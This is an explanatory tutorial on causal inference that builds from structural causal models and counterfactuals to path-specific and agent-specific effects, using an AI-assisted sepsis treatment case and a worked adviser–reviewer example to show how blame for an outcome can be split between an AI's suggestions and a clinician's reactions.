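# Agent-specific effects: separating what an agent does from what happens through others

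## The question, and the causal models needed to ask it

An agent-specific effect measures how much one agent's action changed an outcome by changing what certain other agents went on to do. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a doctor or a piece of software. The measure belongs to causal inference, the field that studies how to tell what causes what. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Agent-Specific Effects* with accountability in mind. When a series of decisions by several parties ends badly, people want to know whose decisions mattered, and the consequences of one decision often depend on how the others reacted to it.

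The paper's main example comes from intensive care. A patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system suggests a treatment based on the patient's state. A clinician sees both the patient and the suggestion, and either follows the suggestion or chooses another treatment. The patient's state and the treatment given then determine the outcome. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient did badly. Would treatment E have been a better suggestion?

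The obvious way to find out is to imagine the AI suggesting E, let everything after that run its course, and calculate the chance that the patient would have avoided the bad outcome. A high chance could mean that E is the better treatment and the AI made a mistake, but it could also mean that the clinician distrusts E and would have overridden it with a third treatment that works. In that case, suggesting E would have helped even though the patient never received it. Triantafyllou and colleagues start from the worry that the improvement may come from the clinician's response to the suggestion, while E itself is no better for the patient than C. A high chance is therefore not a reliable measure of the AI's medical judgement.

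To tell these two explanations apart, we need a precise account of "what would have happened if", and most of the tools for that predate the problem.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The standard tool is the structural causal model. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives an overview of it and dates its basic elements to the mid-1990s, though the geneticist Sewall Wright was already combining equations with causal diagrams in the 1920s. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, in which the variable's direct causes and its own noise term fix its value:

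$$V^i := f^i(PA^i, U^i)$$

Here $PA^i$ denotes the direct causes (the "parents") of $V^i$, and the noise term $U^i$ represents all the causes of $V^i$ that the model leaves out. The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise terms. Once every noise term has a value, the equations determine all the other variables, so all the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains the idea with a gas grill, simple enough to need no noise at all:

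- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the igniter on, the meat in place and the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done (also a 3). A model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so the grill's graph has arrows from the knob to the gas level, from the gas level to the flame, and from the flame to the meat. The missing arrows matter just as much. Leaving out an arrow from the knob to the meat amounts to claiming that turning the knob affects the meat only through the flame. Pearl insists that such claims can't come from data alone, because every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation without experiment can't test.

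An intervention, written $do(X := x)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with the fixed value $x$ and leaves all the other equations unchanged. If we set the flame to 1 by hand, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3, because the flame does not affect the gas in this model. Someone who only observed a flame of 1, and knew the igniter was on, would infer that the gas was low. That inference fails under the intervention because the flame no longer depends on the gas.

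Let $Z_x$ be the value that a variable $Z$ would have taken under the intervention $do(X := x)$. A natural intervention, $do(Z := Z_x)$, gives $Z$ that value without changing $X$. In the grill example, this could mean leaving the knob at 3 but setting the flame to whatever it would have been with the knob at 1. In such a simple model, this is the same as setting the flame to 1 by hand. When there is noise, an ordinary ("hard") intervention sets $Z$ to the same constant every time, whereas a natural one sets it to the value it would have taken under $do(X := x)$ given the noise on that occasion.

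When people are involved, it often makes sense to use the natural version, which gives a variable the value it would have had in another scenario. For example, suppose the AI suggested C, but we let the clinician do whatever she would have done on hearing E. This doesn't specify a fixed treatment, because her reaction to E depends on things about her and that day that are treated as noise in the model. Path-specific effects (which travel only along chosen arrows of the graph) and agent-specific effects both rely on values taken from another scenario in this way.

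Triantafyllou and colleagues assume throughout that the causal graph has no loops, that each variable takes finitely many values, and that the noise terms are independent of one another. Independence is the hardest of these to satisfy in practice. It fails, for example, if the AI and the clinician both read a lab result that the model omits, because their noise terms are then correlated.

### Counterfactuals: the same luck, a different act

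An intervention by itself answers a general question about how patients like this one do when the AI suggests E. But the question about the sepsis patient concerns a single case that has already happened, so the answer should take into account the patient's decline under C, which is evidence of how sick the patient was.

The usual method has three steps. *Abduction* infers the noise terms from what happened. *Action* intervenes on the model to change the act in question. *Prediction* then recomputes the outcome from the changed model, keeping the inferred noise. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, points out that this procedure is the definition of a counterfactual in a structural causal model. The steps therefore do not approximate some separately defined quantity.

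Pearl's own illustration is a straight line. Let $y = \beta x + u_Y$, and suppose that in some particular case $x$ was $x_0$ and $y$ was $y_0$. Abduction gives $u_Y = y_0 - \beta x_0$. Changing $x$ to $x_1$ and recomputing gives

$$Y_{x_1} = \beta x_1 + u_Y = y_0 + \beta (x_1 - x_0).$$

Suppose $\beta = 2$, and in one case $x = 1$ and $y = 5$. The noise in that case must have been 3, so if $x$ had been 4, $y$ would have been 11. Someone who ignored the case and assumed the average noise of zero would have predicted 8, which is 3 less because it leaves out this case's noise. *What is a counterfactual*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of asking how a dice game would have gone with a different move and the same die roll.

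In most models, unlike a straight line, many settings of the noise may fit what happened, so abduction yields a probability distribution over them. The answer is then a probability too ("an 82% chance that the treatment would have worked"). *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* identifies abduction as the step that takes the most computation, because it means running the model in reverse, from results to the noise that produced them.

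*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) makes explicit that holding the noise fixed is a choice. On the interventional reading, the background conditions are the same in the factual and counterfactual worlds, and any difference between them comes from a changed equation. One could instead keep every equation and suppose that the background had been different. On that reading, if the AI had suggested E, the patient must have looked different on admission. The interventional reading seems right for judging an act, because if we supposed that the patient had been healthier to begin with, we would credit E with an improvement it didn't cause.

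### Several agents over time

The sepsis case so far has one suggestion and one response. Real treatment goes on for days, and each decision shapes the situation in which the next one falls. The usual model for this is the multi-agent Markov decision process, which Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, put forward as a general framework for studying how agents coordinate. It consists of:

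- a set of states, such as the possible conditions of a patient;
- a set of $n$ agents, each with a set of available actions;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agents jointly take actions $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$;
- a number of time-steps $h$, and a probability distribution over the starting state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions. Each agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, the probability that it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. The factual run (the papers say "trajectory") is the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred.

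A decision process on its own isn't yet a causal model, because it leaves open what the agents will do. Fix their policies and that gap closes. Every state and every action now has a rule that produces it, and the rules take the form of structural equations:

$$S_0 := f^{S_0}(U^{S_0}), \qquad S_t := f^{S_t}(S_{t-1}, \mathbf{A}_{t-1}, U^{S_t}), \qquad A_{i,t} := f^{A_{i,t}}(S_t, U^{A_{i,t}}).$$

The previous state and the agents' previous actions, plus noise, determine the new state. The current state, plus noise, determines each agent's next action. All the randomness is in the noise terms. Suppose a clinician overrides the AI 30% of the time in a certain state. The model can draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and have her override whenever it falls below 0.3. Her observable behaviour is unchanged, but an analyst can now infer the number and hold it fixed. Buesing and colleagues showed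 in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) how to write single-agent decision processes as structural causal models, even when the agent sees only part of the state. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the result extends directly to multiple agents.

The translation isn't unique, because several causal models can reproduce the same decision process and policies but imply different outcomes for what would have happened in a particular run.

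Fixing the policies also narrows the question. In the counterfactual world, the clinician may act differently because she faces a different suggestion or a sicker patient, but her policy stays the same, so she doesn't become suspicious of an AI that has started recommending odd things. This assumption is probably harmless over a single course of treatment, but it would be worse over a year of working together.

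The equations above also have all the agents acting at once, whereas the clinician in the sepsis case waits for the AI's suggestion. Turn-taking is a special case of the same model, because the first agent's action becomes part of the state that the second agent sees.

### Total effects

The simplest causal question about an action is how much it matters overall. For an intervention $do(X := x)$, compared with a reference value $x^*$, the *total causal effect* on an outcome $y$ is

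$$\mathrm{TCE}_{x,x^*}(y) = P(y_x) - P(y_{x^*}),$$

where $P(y_x)$ is the probability of $y$ once $X$ has the value $x$. This is the quantity that a randomised trial estimates, an average over everything the noise might do.

The *total counterfactual effect* asks about one factual run. It is how much the outcome of that run would have changed had one action been different and everything after it had followed. In probabilities, for a run $\tau$,

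$$\mathrm{TCFE}_{x}(y \mid \tau) = P(y_x \mid \tau) - P(y \mid \tau).$$

The last term is simply 1 if $y$ happened in the run and 0 if it didn't. For outcomes on a numerical scale, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use expected values:

$$\mathrm{TCFE}_{a}(Y \mid \tau) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{a} \mid \tau] - \tau(Y),$$

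that is, the expected score had the agent taken action $a$, given all that happened in the run, minus the actual score.

They illustrate it with a simulated sepsis run in which treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation, which includes mechanical ventilation. If she had overridden it and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 82%. Since it actually failed, the total counterfactual effect of the override on success is 0.82. A program can estimate this effect by following the three steps. It draws noise values that fit the run, switches the action, and replays everything from there, then averages the results over many repetitions. Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100 draws for each effect in their experiments.

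The total causal effect can be zero even when the counterfactual total effect is large, as Pearl's example of a clinical trial shows. Suppose half the patients die in each arm of the trial, treated and untreated. The total causal effect is then zero. This could be because the treatment does nothing, or because it kills half the patients and saves the other half, who would have died without it. The trial can't distinguish these cases because no patient is observed both with and without the treatment. For a patient who took the treatment and died, withholding it would have changed nothing in the first case and would certainly have saved them in the second. Questions of blame are nearly always about a particular run, such as this patient's treatment and death, so they call for the counterfactual total effect.

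### The adviser and the reviewer

The sepsis simulations are too big to work through by hand, so the following two-round example uses invented rules and numbers and is small enough for readers to check every figure.

In round 1, an adviser recommends treatment C or treatment E. A reviewer accepts E but overrides C. A patient who gets E ends the round stable. If the reviewer accepted C instead, the patient would end the round weak. Any override leaves the patient critical.

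In round 2 the reviewer looks only at the patient's state, no longer at the recommendation, and gives a drug unless the patient is stable. The final score depends on the patient's state and on the drug:

| Patient after round 1 | Score without the drug | Score with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 100 | 90 |
| Weak | 40 | 10 |
| Critical | 20 | 0 |

Both the reviewer and the adviser make bad choices in this example. The drug lowers the score in every row, so the reviewer's habit of giving it to sick patients is bad. Overriding also leaves the patient worse off than accepting either treatment. The adviser's C is a worse treatment than E, even when the reviewer accepts it.

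In the factual run, the adviser recommends C, the reviewer overrides it, the patient becomes critical, the reviewer gives the drug, and the score is 0. Nothing in the example is random, so abduction is unnecessary and we can compute the counterfactual by applying the rules. Had the adviser recommended E, the reviewer would have accepted it, the patient would have been stable, the reviewer would not have given the drug, and the score would have been 100. The total counterfactual effect of recommending E is therefore 100 − 0 = 100.

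### What the total counts, and what it hides

There is a good case for holding the adviser responsible for all 100 points, because the bad outcome would not have occurred without the recommendation of C. Lawyers call this the "but for" test, and it has a long tradition in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) says the basic idea, popular since David Lewis's work in 1973, is to explain causal claims through conditionals of the form "if the one event had not occurred, the other would not have occurred". In the structural-model version, as *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* summarises it, A causes B exactly when some intervention on A would change B, or at least change the probabilities of its values. Neither account excludes effects that pass through somebody else. According to Triantafyllou and colleagues, many studies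 of responsibility, fairness and harm often rely on the total counterfactual effect.

The reviewer's rules are part of the world in which the adviser acts, as much as the patient's physiology is. If the adviser knows that the reviewer overrides C and that overrides go badly, then recommending C is a reliable way of making the patient critical, and it would be odd to excuse the recommendation because the harm came through a colleague. Advisers work through other people by definition, so if effects through others didn't count, no adviser could be responsible for anything, and the same would go for managers and generals.

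Still, the "but for" test has well-known failures, and, like the trouble in the sepsis case, one of them arises from another agent's readiness to act. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causal Models* entry, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. The window would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown, so the total effect of her throw is zero, although her rock broke the window. In the sepsis case, the reviewer's readiness to override C can instead inflate the adviser's total effect.

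Totals also overlap. If the recommendation of C stays and only the reviewer's override changes to an acceptance, the patient is weak, the reviewer gives the drug, and the score is 10. If only the drug decision changes, the patient is critical and goes without the drug, and the score is 20. The three single changes have totals of 100, 10 and 20, which add up to 130, although only 100 points were at stake. A defender of the total can reasonably reply that two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, so responsibility need not divide into shares that add up to the whole. But we still can't infer an agent's share from its total.

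The more serious difficulty is that very different situations can have the same total. If we change one rule so that an accepted C leaves the patient stable, as E does, the factual run still ends at 0 and the run with E at 100, so the total is still 100. Yet C is now as good a treatment as E, and the only problem with recommending it is that the reviewer will override it. If we instead change the original rules so that the reviewer accepts everything and C by itself makes the patient critical, the score is again 0 with C and 100 with E. But now the adviser chose a dangerous treatment, and the reviewer only added a harmful drug at the end, which lowered the score by 20 points. A hospital would want to deal with the reviewer's overrides in the first case and the adviser's judgement in the second, but it couldn't tell from the total of 100 which one to deal with.

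## Direct and path-specific effects: counting only chosen routes

An older answer to this problem is to sort an effect by the routes it takes. Mediation analysis, the part of causal inference that deals with intermediate causes, measures how much of a total effect travels along particular chains of arrows. Its stock example is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes thrombosis more likely, so the pill's total effect depends on how many of the women taking it would otherwise have become pregnant. Pearl points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) that the effect that bypasses pregnancy doesn't vary this way. It reflects a stable biological relationship, so a finding from one population should carry over to another.

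The definitions below follow Pearl's paper. Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure" direct effect, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let $X$ be the action, with a reference value $x^*$ and an alternative $x$. Let $Y$ be the outcome and $Z$ the intermediate variables whose contribution we want to separate. Let $Y_{x,z}$ be the outcome when $X$ is $x$ and $Z$ is $z$.

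The *controlled direct effect* compares the two actions while someone holds $Z$ at a chosen level:

$$\mathrm{CDE}_z(x,x^*;Y) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,z} - Y_{x^*,z}]$$

The controlled direct effect is useful for planning a policy that will set $Z$ for everybody. In Pearl's running example, a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin ($Z$). The aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. A hospital deciding whether to encourage aspirin during the treatment needs to know the drug's effect both with and without aspirin.

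The *natural direct effect* leaves $Z$ wherever it would have been under the reference action:

$$\mathrm{NDE}(x,x^*;Y) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

The natural direct effect predicts how much of an effect would remain if someone blocked the routes through $Z$. Suppose the manufacturer stops the drug from causing headaches. Patients will then take whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug, which is a lot for some and none for others, and the natural direct effect is the drug's benefit under those conditions. Setting everyone's headaches to zero in the model would give the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for other reasons.

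The *natural indirect effect* does the opposite. It leaves the action alone and changes only $Z$:

$$\mathrm{NIE}(x,x^*;Y) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

The natural indirect effect measures what the reaction to an action would do without the action itself. In the drug example, we withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. This effect has no controlled version, because holding variables constant can't block a direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$.

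Direct and indirect effects don't generally add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without the extra aspirin. If aspirin does nothing on its own either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, and yet the patient recovers with the treatment and not without it. What does hold in general is

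$$\mathrm{TE}(x,x^*;Y) = \mathrm{NIE}(x,x^*;Y) - \mathrm{NDE}(x^*,x;Y),$$

where TE is the total effect and the last term is the direct effect of the change in the opposite direction. Count recovery as 1. Taking the drug away from this patient while leaving the aspirin loses the recovery, a direct effect of −1, so the total is 0 − (−1) = 1. In linear models, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, and the two parts do add up.

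Most of these examples are medical, but Pearl also applies the definitions to a case with two agents. A firm deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. The firm might instead consider a bluff, in which the competitor believes the decision is real while the firm's own staff have secret instructions to ignore it. The payoff from the bluff is the natural indirect effect, which is the effect the decision would have through the competitor's reaction alone.

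### The adviser's 100 points, split by route

In the adviser–reviewer example, let $Z$ be the reviewer's two actions, the override in round 1 and the drug in round 2. If we hold both as they were and change the recommendation from C to E, the reviewer still overrides it and the score stays 0. The natural direct effect of recommending E is therefore 0.

The controlled direct effect depends on what we make the reviewer do. If the reviewer overrides the recommendation, the effect is 0, but that doesn't mean E is no better than C. If the reviewer accepts the recommendation and withholds the drug, E scores 100 and C scores 40, a difference of 60. If the reviewer accepts it and gives the drug, the scores are 90 and 10, a difference of 80. A hospital that wants to judge the adviser's medical opinion should look at the 60 or the 80, because a case in which the patient never gets the treatment can't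 show how good it is.

For the natural indirect effect, the adviser still recommends C, but the reviewer acts as though the recommendation had been E, accepting it and later withholding the drug. The patient is weak and untreated, so the score is 40. The other 60 points appear only when the patient also gets E.

These numbers do separate the situations that the total could not. The table adds the two altered versions of the example from the end of the first section:

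| Version of the example | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect | Controlled direct effect (accept, no drug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Accepted C is as good as E | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reviewer accepts everything; C makes the patient critical | 100 | 90 | 20 | 80 |

The effect is entirely indirect in the middle row and mostly direct in the bottom row, so the hospital would now know whom to talk to.

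The direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through any variable in $Z$, so the split depends on which variables we include. If we had included the patient's condition, the natural direct effect would be 0 in every row, because a recommendation can only affect the score through the patient.

### Choosing the arrows

Sometimes a cause acts through several intermediate variables, and only some of those routes are of interest. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches, which patients treat with antibiotics and painkillers. A doctor who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, while all its other effects still occurred. This is neither the direct nor the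 indirect effect of AZT.

A path-specific effect covers such cases. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose the set $g$ of arrows along which the effect may travel.
2. Run the model under the reference action $x^*$ and write down the value of every variable.
3. Set the action to $x$, keep the noise the same, and recompute the variables in order, causes before effects. For each arrow in $g$, use the newly computed value of the variable at its tail. For every other arrow, use the value written down in step 2.
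4. Subtract the outcome under $x^*$ from the new outcome.

In symbols, each equation $f^i(pa^i, u^i)$ becomes

$$f^i_g = f^i\big(pa^i(g),\; pa^i(\bar g)^*,\; u^i\big),$$

where $pa^i(g)$ are the direct causes whose arrows we chose and $pa^i(\bar g)^*$ are the old values of the rest. Switching off an arrow therefore doesn't delete it. The variable at its head still gets an input, but it's the input from the reference run.

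Pearl's illustration has an action $X$ that affects $Z$ and $W$, while $Z$ affects both $W$ and the outcome $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$. To isolate the route $X \to Z \to W \to Y$, we compute

$$z = f_Z(x, u_Z), \qquad w = f_W(z, x^*, u_W), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*, w, u_Y).$$

The variable $Z$ now has two values at once, a new one that goes into $W$ and an old one, $z^*$, that goes into $Y$. No intervention that fixes $Z$ at a single value could do this. If there is only one intermediate variable, choosing only the arrow $X \to Y$ gives the natural direct effect, and choosing all the other arrows gives the natural indirect effect. Path-specific effects thus generalise both, although for some choices of arrows they cannot be computed even from ideal experiments.

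### Why routes matter: the case of fairness

The best argument for this approach is that many moral and legal judgements already depend on the route an effect takes. In a 1996 employment case that Pearl quotes, a US appeals court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". That is close to a definition of the natural direct effect. An employer doesn't have to show that race has no influence on who gets hired, since race may have affected applicants' schooling long before they applied.

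Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision about someone as fair if it would have been the same had the person's sex or race been different *only along the unfair routes*. Their example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam regard the influence of sex through the choice of department as fair, but a direct influence of sex on the decision as unfair. The total effect combines both influences, so a university that tried to bring it to zero would have to compensate for the applicants' own choices.

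Researchers now use the method to audit AI systems. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,884 artificial résumés from US population statistics and had language and vision models score their suitability for a job. They split the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts: one through education and work experience, which US law may excuse as a business necessity; one through name and address, which it doesn't excuse; and a direct remainder. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and roughly cancelled, so an auditor looking only at the total effect would have passed those systems. In another 6, the only significant effect ran through education and work experience, so an employer might have a defence.

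One of their results shows how much the direct effect depends on the list of variables. Of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not reveal the trait, 49 had a significant direct effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred the trait from details such as names and education. But these are on the list of intermediate variables, so their influence should count as indirect. A possible explanation is that the estimation sorts variables with many values into broad categories and counts any influence the categories miss as direct.

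In medicine, separating the routes can show what to fix. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate blood oxygen in dark-skinned patients, which can hide a need for help with breathing. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, separated the effect of race on invasive ventilation through the oxygen readings from its effect through other measurements of the patient's health. In two large intensive-care datasets, they found that the effect through the readings was very small on whether patients received ventilation, contrary to earlier work, but larger on how long it lasted. A hospital can address an effect through the readings by replacing its oximeters.

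The mathematics doesn't determine which routes are acceptable, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A critic could argue that women's choice of department at Berkeley resulted from earlier unfair treatment. But once people have agreed on the routes, they can use path-specific effects to measure what they care about. Accountability looks like a natural application, since "through the patient's treatment" and "through the clinician's reaction" also sound like routes.

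### Looking for the route through the clinician

This works well with a single round of treatment. The AI's suggestion affects the outcome directly when the clinician accepts it, and indirectly by influencing whether she accepts it. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the direct path, so the clinician reacts to E, but if she accepts the suggestion, the patient gets C. If we stop the adviser–reviewer example after round 1 and use the scores without the drug, the factual score is 20. A reviewer reacting to E would accept, the patient would get C and be weak, and the score would be 40. So 20 of the total effect's 80 points go through the reviewer.

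The natural indirect effect has a problem in the second round, when the AI makes another suggestion and the clinician makes another decision. If we take the clinician's two decisions as $Z$, the AI's second suggestion can change with the patient's condition. Whenever the clinician accepts that suggestion, the result mixes the effect of her decisions with the effect of a different suggestion from the AI. Path-specific effects seem to avoid this, because we can switch off the arrow from the patient's new condition to the AI's second suggestion, which keeps that suggestion as it was.

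The remaining question is what to do with the arrow from the AI's first suggestion to the patient's next condition. By analogy with the single round, the obvious choice is to switch it off too. In the adviser–reviewer example, the adviser makes no second recommendation, so this is the only arrow to cut. The reviewer reacts to E and accepts. The patient gets C and is weak. In round 2 the reviewer sees a weak patient and gives the drug, and the score is 10. The effect through the reviewer is 10, compared with 40 for the natural indirect effect. They differ because of the drug. If the adviser had really recommended E, the patient would have been stable and the reviewer would not have given the drug, but with the arrow cut, the reviewer never sees a stable patient.

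Triantafyllou and colleagues give an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose the clinician decides whether to override the AI based only on the patient's state, for example by taking over whenever the patient is critical. Changing the suggestion to E then has no immediate effect on her. With the arrow cut, it doesn't affect the patient's next condition either, so everything afterwards stays the same and the path-specific effect is always zero. Yet the suggestion may well have influenced her through the patient. In the numerical example, suppose the reviewer now accepts everything in round 1 but still gives the drug in round 2 unless the patient is stable. Recommending C then leads to a weak patient, the drug and a score of 10. Recommending E would have led the reviewer to withhold the drug, and withholding it from the weak patient would have raised the score to 40. So 30 points depend on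 the reviewer's reaction, but the path-specific effect is 0.

The natural repair is to leave the arrow to the patient's condition switched on, so that the clinician can respond to the patient as E would have left them. The patient then actually gets E, so the calculation also counts E's own effect on the patient. In the original example the result is 100, the same as the total effect. In general, this version equals the total effect with the AI's later suggestions held fixed, and it does not single out the clinician.

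That leads to odd results when the clinician has no influence. Suppose the reviewer accepts everything and never gives the drug. C then scores 40 and E scores 100, so with the arrow on, the "effect through the reviewer" is 60, even though the reviewer does the same thing in both cases. Accepting E does help it reach the patient, but the reviewer would have accepted C too, so the acceptance explains none of the difference between them.

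The same thing happened in simulations. Triantafyllou and colleagues ran a sepsis simulator in which a trust setting controlled how often the clinician accepted the AI's suggestion. At each setting, they collected 100 runs in which treatment failed and identified single action changes that would have given at least an 80% chance of success. They then computed the path-specific effect of these changes, with the arrow to the patient's condition switched on. Even at full trust, when the clinician never overrode the AI, the average effect of the AI's actions "through the clinician" was positive. At zero trust, the clinician overrode every suggestion, so the AI had no influence on the treatment, but the clinician's actions still appeared to have an effect through the AI.

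Holding the AI's second suggestion fixed causes a further problem, whatever we do with the other arrow. The clinician sees that suggestion before making her second decision. If E had changed the patient's condition, the AI might have suggested something else, and she would have reacted to that. In both versions she reacts to the old suggestion instead, so the calculation leaves out part of her response to E.

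Another set of arrows might do better, but there is little to guide the choice. In their later paper on decomposing counterfactual effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the number of paths from an action to the outcome can grow exponentially, and that many have no clear practical meaning. If two agents act at the same time, the patient's condition at one step can affect the next condition directly or through either agent's action, which makes three routes per step. An action at the start of a 20-step treatment then has $3^{19}$ paths to the final state, more than a billion. An analyst chooses arrows rather than whole paths, so nobody has to examine every path, but the analyst still needs a reason to choose some arrows over others. "Through the clinician" doesn't provide one, because the clinician acts at every step and nearly everything that happens to the patient affects what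 she does next.

Switching arrows on and off can't give 40 in the adviser–reviewer example, because that number requires two different recomputed values of the patient's condition. The reviewer has to decide about the drug as if the patient were stable, as E would have left them, while the score has to come from a weak patient who received C with the reviewer's approval. A path-specific calculation has only the factual value (critical) and one recomputed value, which is weak if the arrow from the recommendation to the patient is off and stable if it is on.

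## Agent-specific effects: counting what passes through chosen agents

Triantafyllou and colleagues get around this limit by letting the reviewer respond to one run of events while the patient goes through another. Their measure, the agent-specific effect, compares three runs of the same model (they call them worlds), all with the same noise:

- In the *alternative run*, the agent takes the alternative action, and everything afterwards follows from it.
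- In the *factual run*, the agent takes the action it really took.
- In the *mixed run*, the agent takes its factual action again. From then on, the effect agents do whatever they did in the alternative run, and all the other agents do whatever they did in the factual run.

The effect agents are the ones through whom we want to measure the effect. The agent-specific effect is the outcome of the mixed run minus the outcome of the factual run.

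In the adviser–reviewer example, let the reviewer be the only effect agent. In the alternative run, the adviser recommends E, the reviewer accepts, the patient is stable, and the reviewer gives no drug. We keep only the reviewer's two actions from this run, "accept" and "no drug". In the mixed run, the adviser recommends C, as in the factual run. The reviewer still accepts, C leaves the patient weak, and the reviewer still gives no drug. The score is 40, compared with 0 in the factual run, so the reviewer-specific effect of recommending E is 40.

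The mixed run couldn't happen if everyone kept to their rules, because this reviewer never accepts C and never leaves a weak patient without the drug. We can picture it as a deception, like the firm's bluff in Pearl's example. Someone tells the reviewer that the adviser recommended E, and later that the patient is stable, while the patient is really getting C. The reviewer then behaves as they would have under E, but the patient gets none of E's medical benefit. The 40 points are what the recommendation would have achieved only by changing the reviewer's behaviour.

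The table compares this measure with the two path-specific effects that seemed the most natural candidates. Those two effects differ in whether the arrow from the recommendation to the patient's condition is on or off. Each row is a version of the example that caused problems for at least one measure.

| Version of the example | Total effect | Path-specific, arrow off | Path-specific, arrow on | Reviewer-specific |
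|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 100 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Accepted C is as good as E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer accepts everything; C makes the patient critical | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Reviewer accepts everything, but still gives the drug unless the patient is stable | 90 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Reviewer accepts everything and never gives the drug | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the reviewer acts the same under C and E, so the mixed run is identical to the factual run and the effect must be 0. In the row above it, the new measure counts the 30 points that depend on the reviewer's response to the patient's condition.

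### The two definitions

Triantafyllou and colleagues define the effect in an interventional version, which averages over everything the noise might do, and a counterfactual version, which concerns one factual run. The interventional version is

$$\mathrm{ASE}^{\mathbf N}_{a,\,a^*}(y) = P(y_{a^*})_{M^{do(I)}} - P(y_{a^*})_M,$$

where

$$I = \Big\{ A_{j,k} := \begin{cases} (A_{j,k})_{a} & \text{if } j \in \mathbf N \\ (A_{j,k})_{a^*} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \;\Big|\; k > t \Big\}.$$

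The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $M$ is the structural causal model, and $\mathbf N$ is the set of effect agents.
- $a$ is the alternative action of agent $i$ at time-step $t$, and $a^*$ is the reference action we compare it with.
- $A_{j,k}$ is the action of some agent $j$ at a later time-step $k$. When agents take turns, the reviewer's reply counts as later than the recommendation.
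- $I$ is a list of natural interventions, one for each later action. The upper line gives the effect agents' actions the values they would have had under the alternative action. The lower line gives everyone else's actions the values they would have had under the reference action.
- $M^{do(I)}$ is the model with all those replacements made. The equations for the states remain as they were, so the patient still responds to whatever the agents do.

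Both terms on the right have the subscript $a^*$, so the alternative action enters the formula only through the list $I$ and never acts on the patient directly.

For a factual run $\tau$, let $a^*$ be the action that agent $i$ really took, and let $\tau(A_{j,k})$ be the recorded value of a later action. The counterfactual version is

$$\text{cf-ASE}^{\mathbf N}_{a}(y\mid\tau) = P(y_{a^*}\mid\tau;M)_{M^{do(I)}} - P(y\mid\tau)_M,$$

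where

$$I = \Big\{ A_{j,k} := \begin{cases} (A_{j,k})_{a} & \text{if } j \in \mathbf N \\ \tau(A_{j,k}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \;\Big|\; k > t \Big\}.$$

The agents outside $\mathbf N$ now repeat their recorded actions, and the last term is again 1 or 0. The notation "$\mid \tau; M$" means that we infer the noise from the run in the original model $M$ before moving to the altered one. We couldn't infer it in the altered model because the reviewer accepts C there, which makes the factual run, with its override, impossible.

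For outcomes on a scale, such as the scores in the example, Triantafyllou and colleagues use expected values in their later paper:

$$\mathrm{ASE}^{\mathbf N}(Y\mid\tau) = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid\tau;M]_{M^{do(I)}} - \tau(Y).$$

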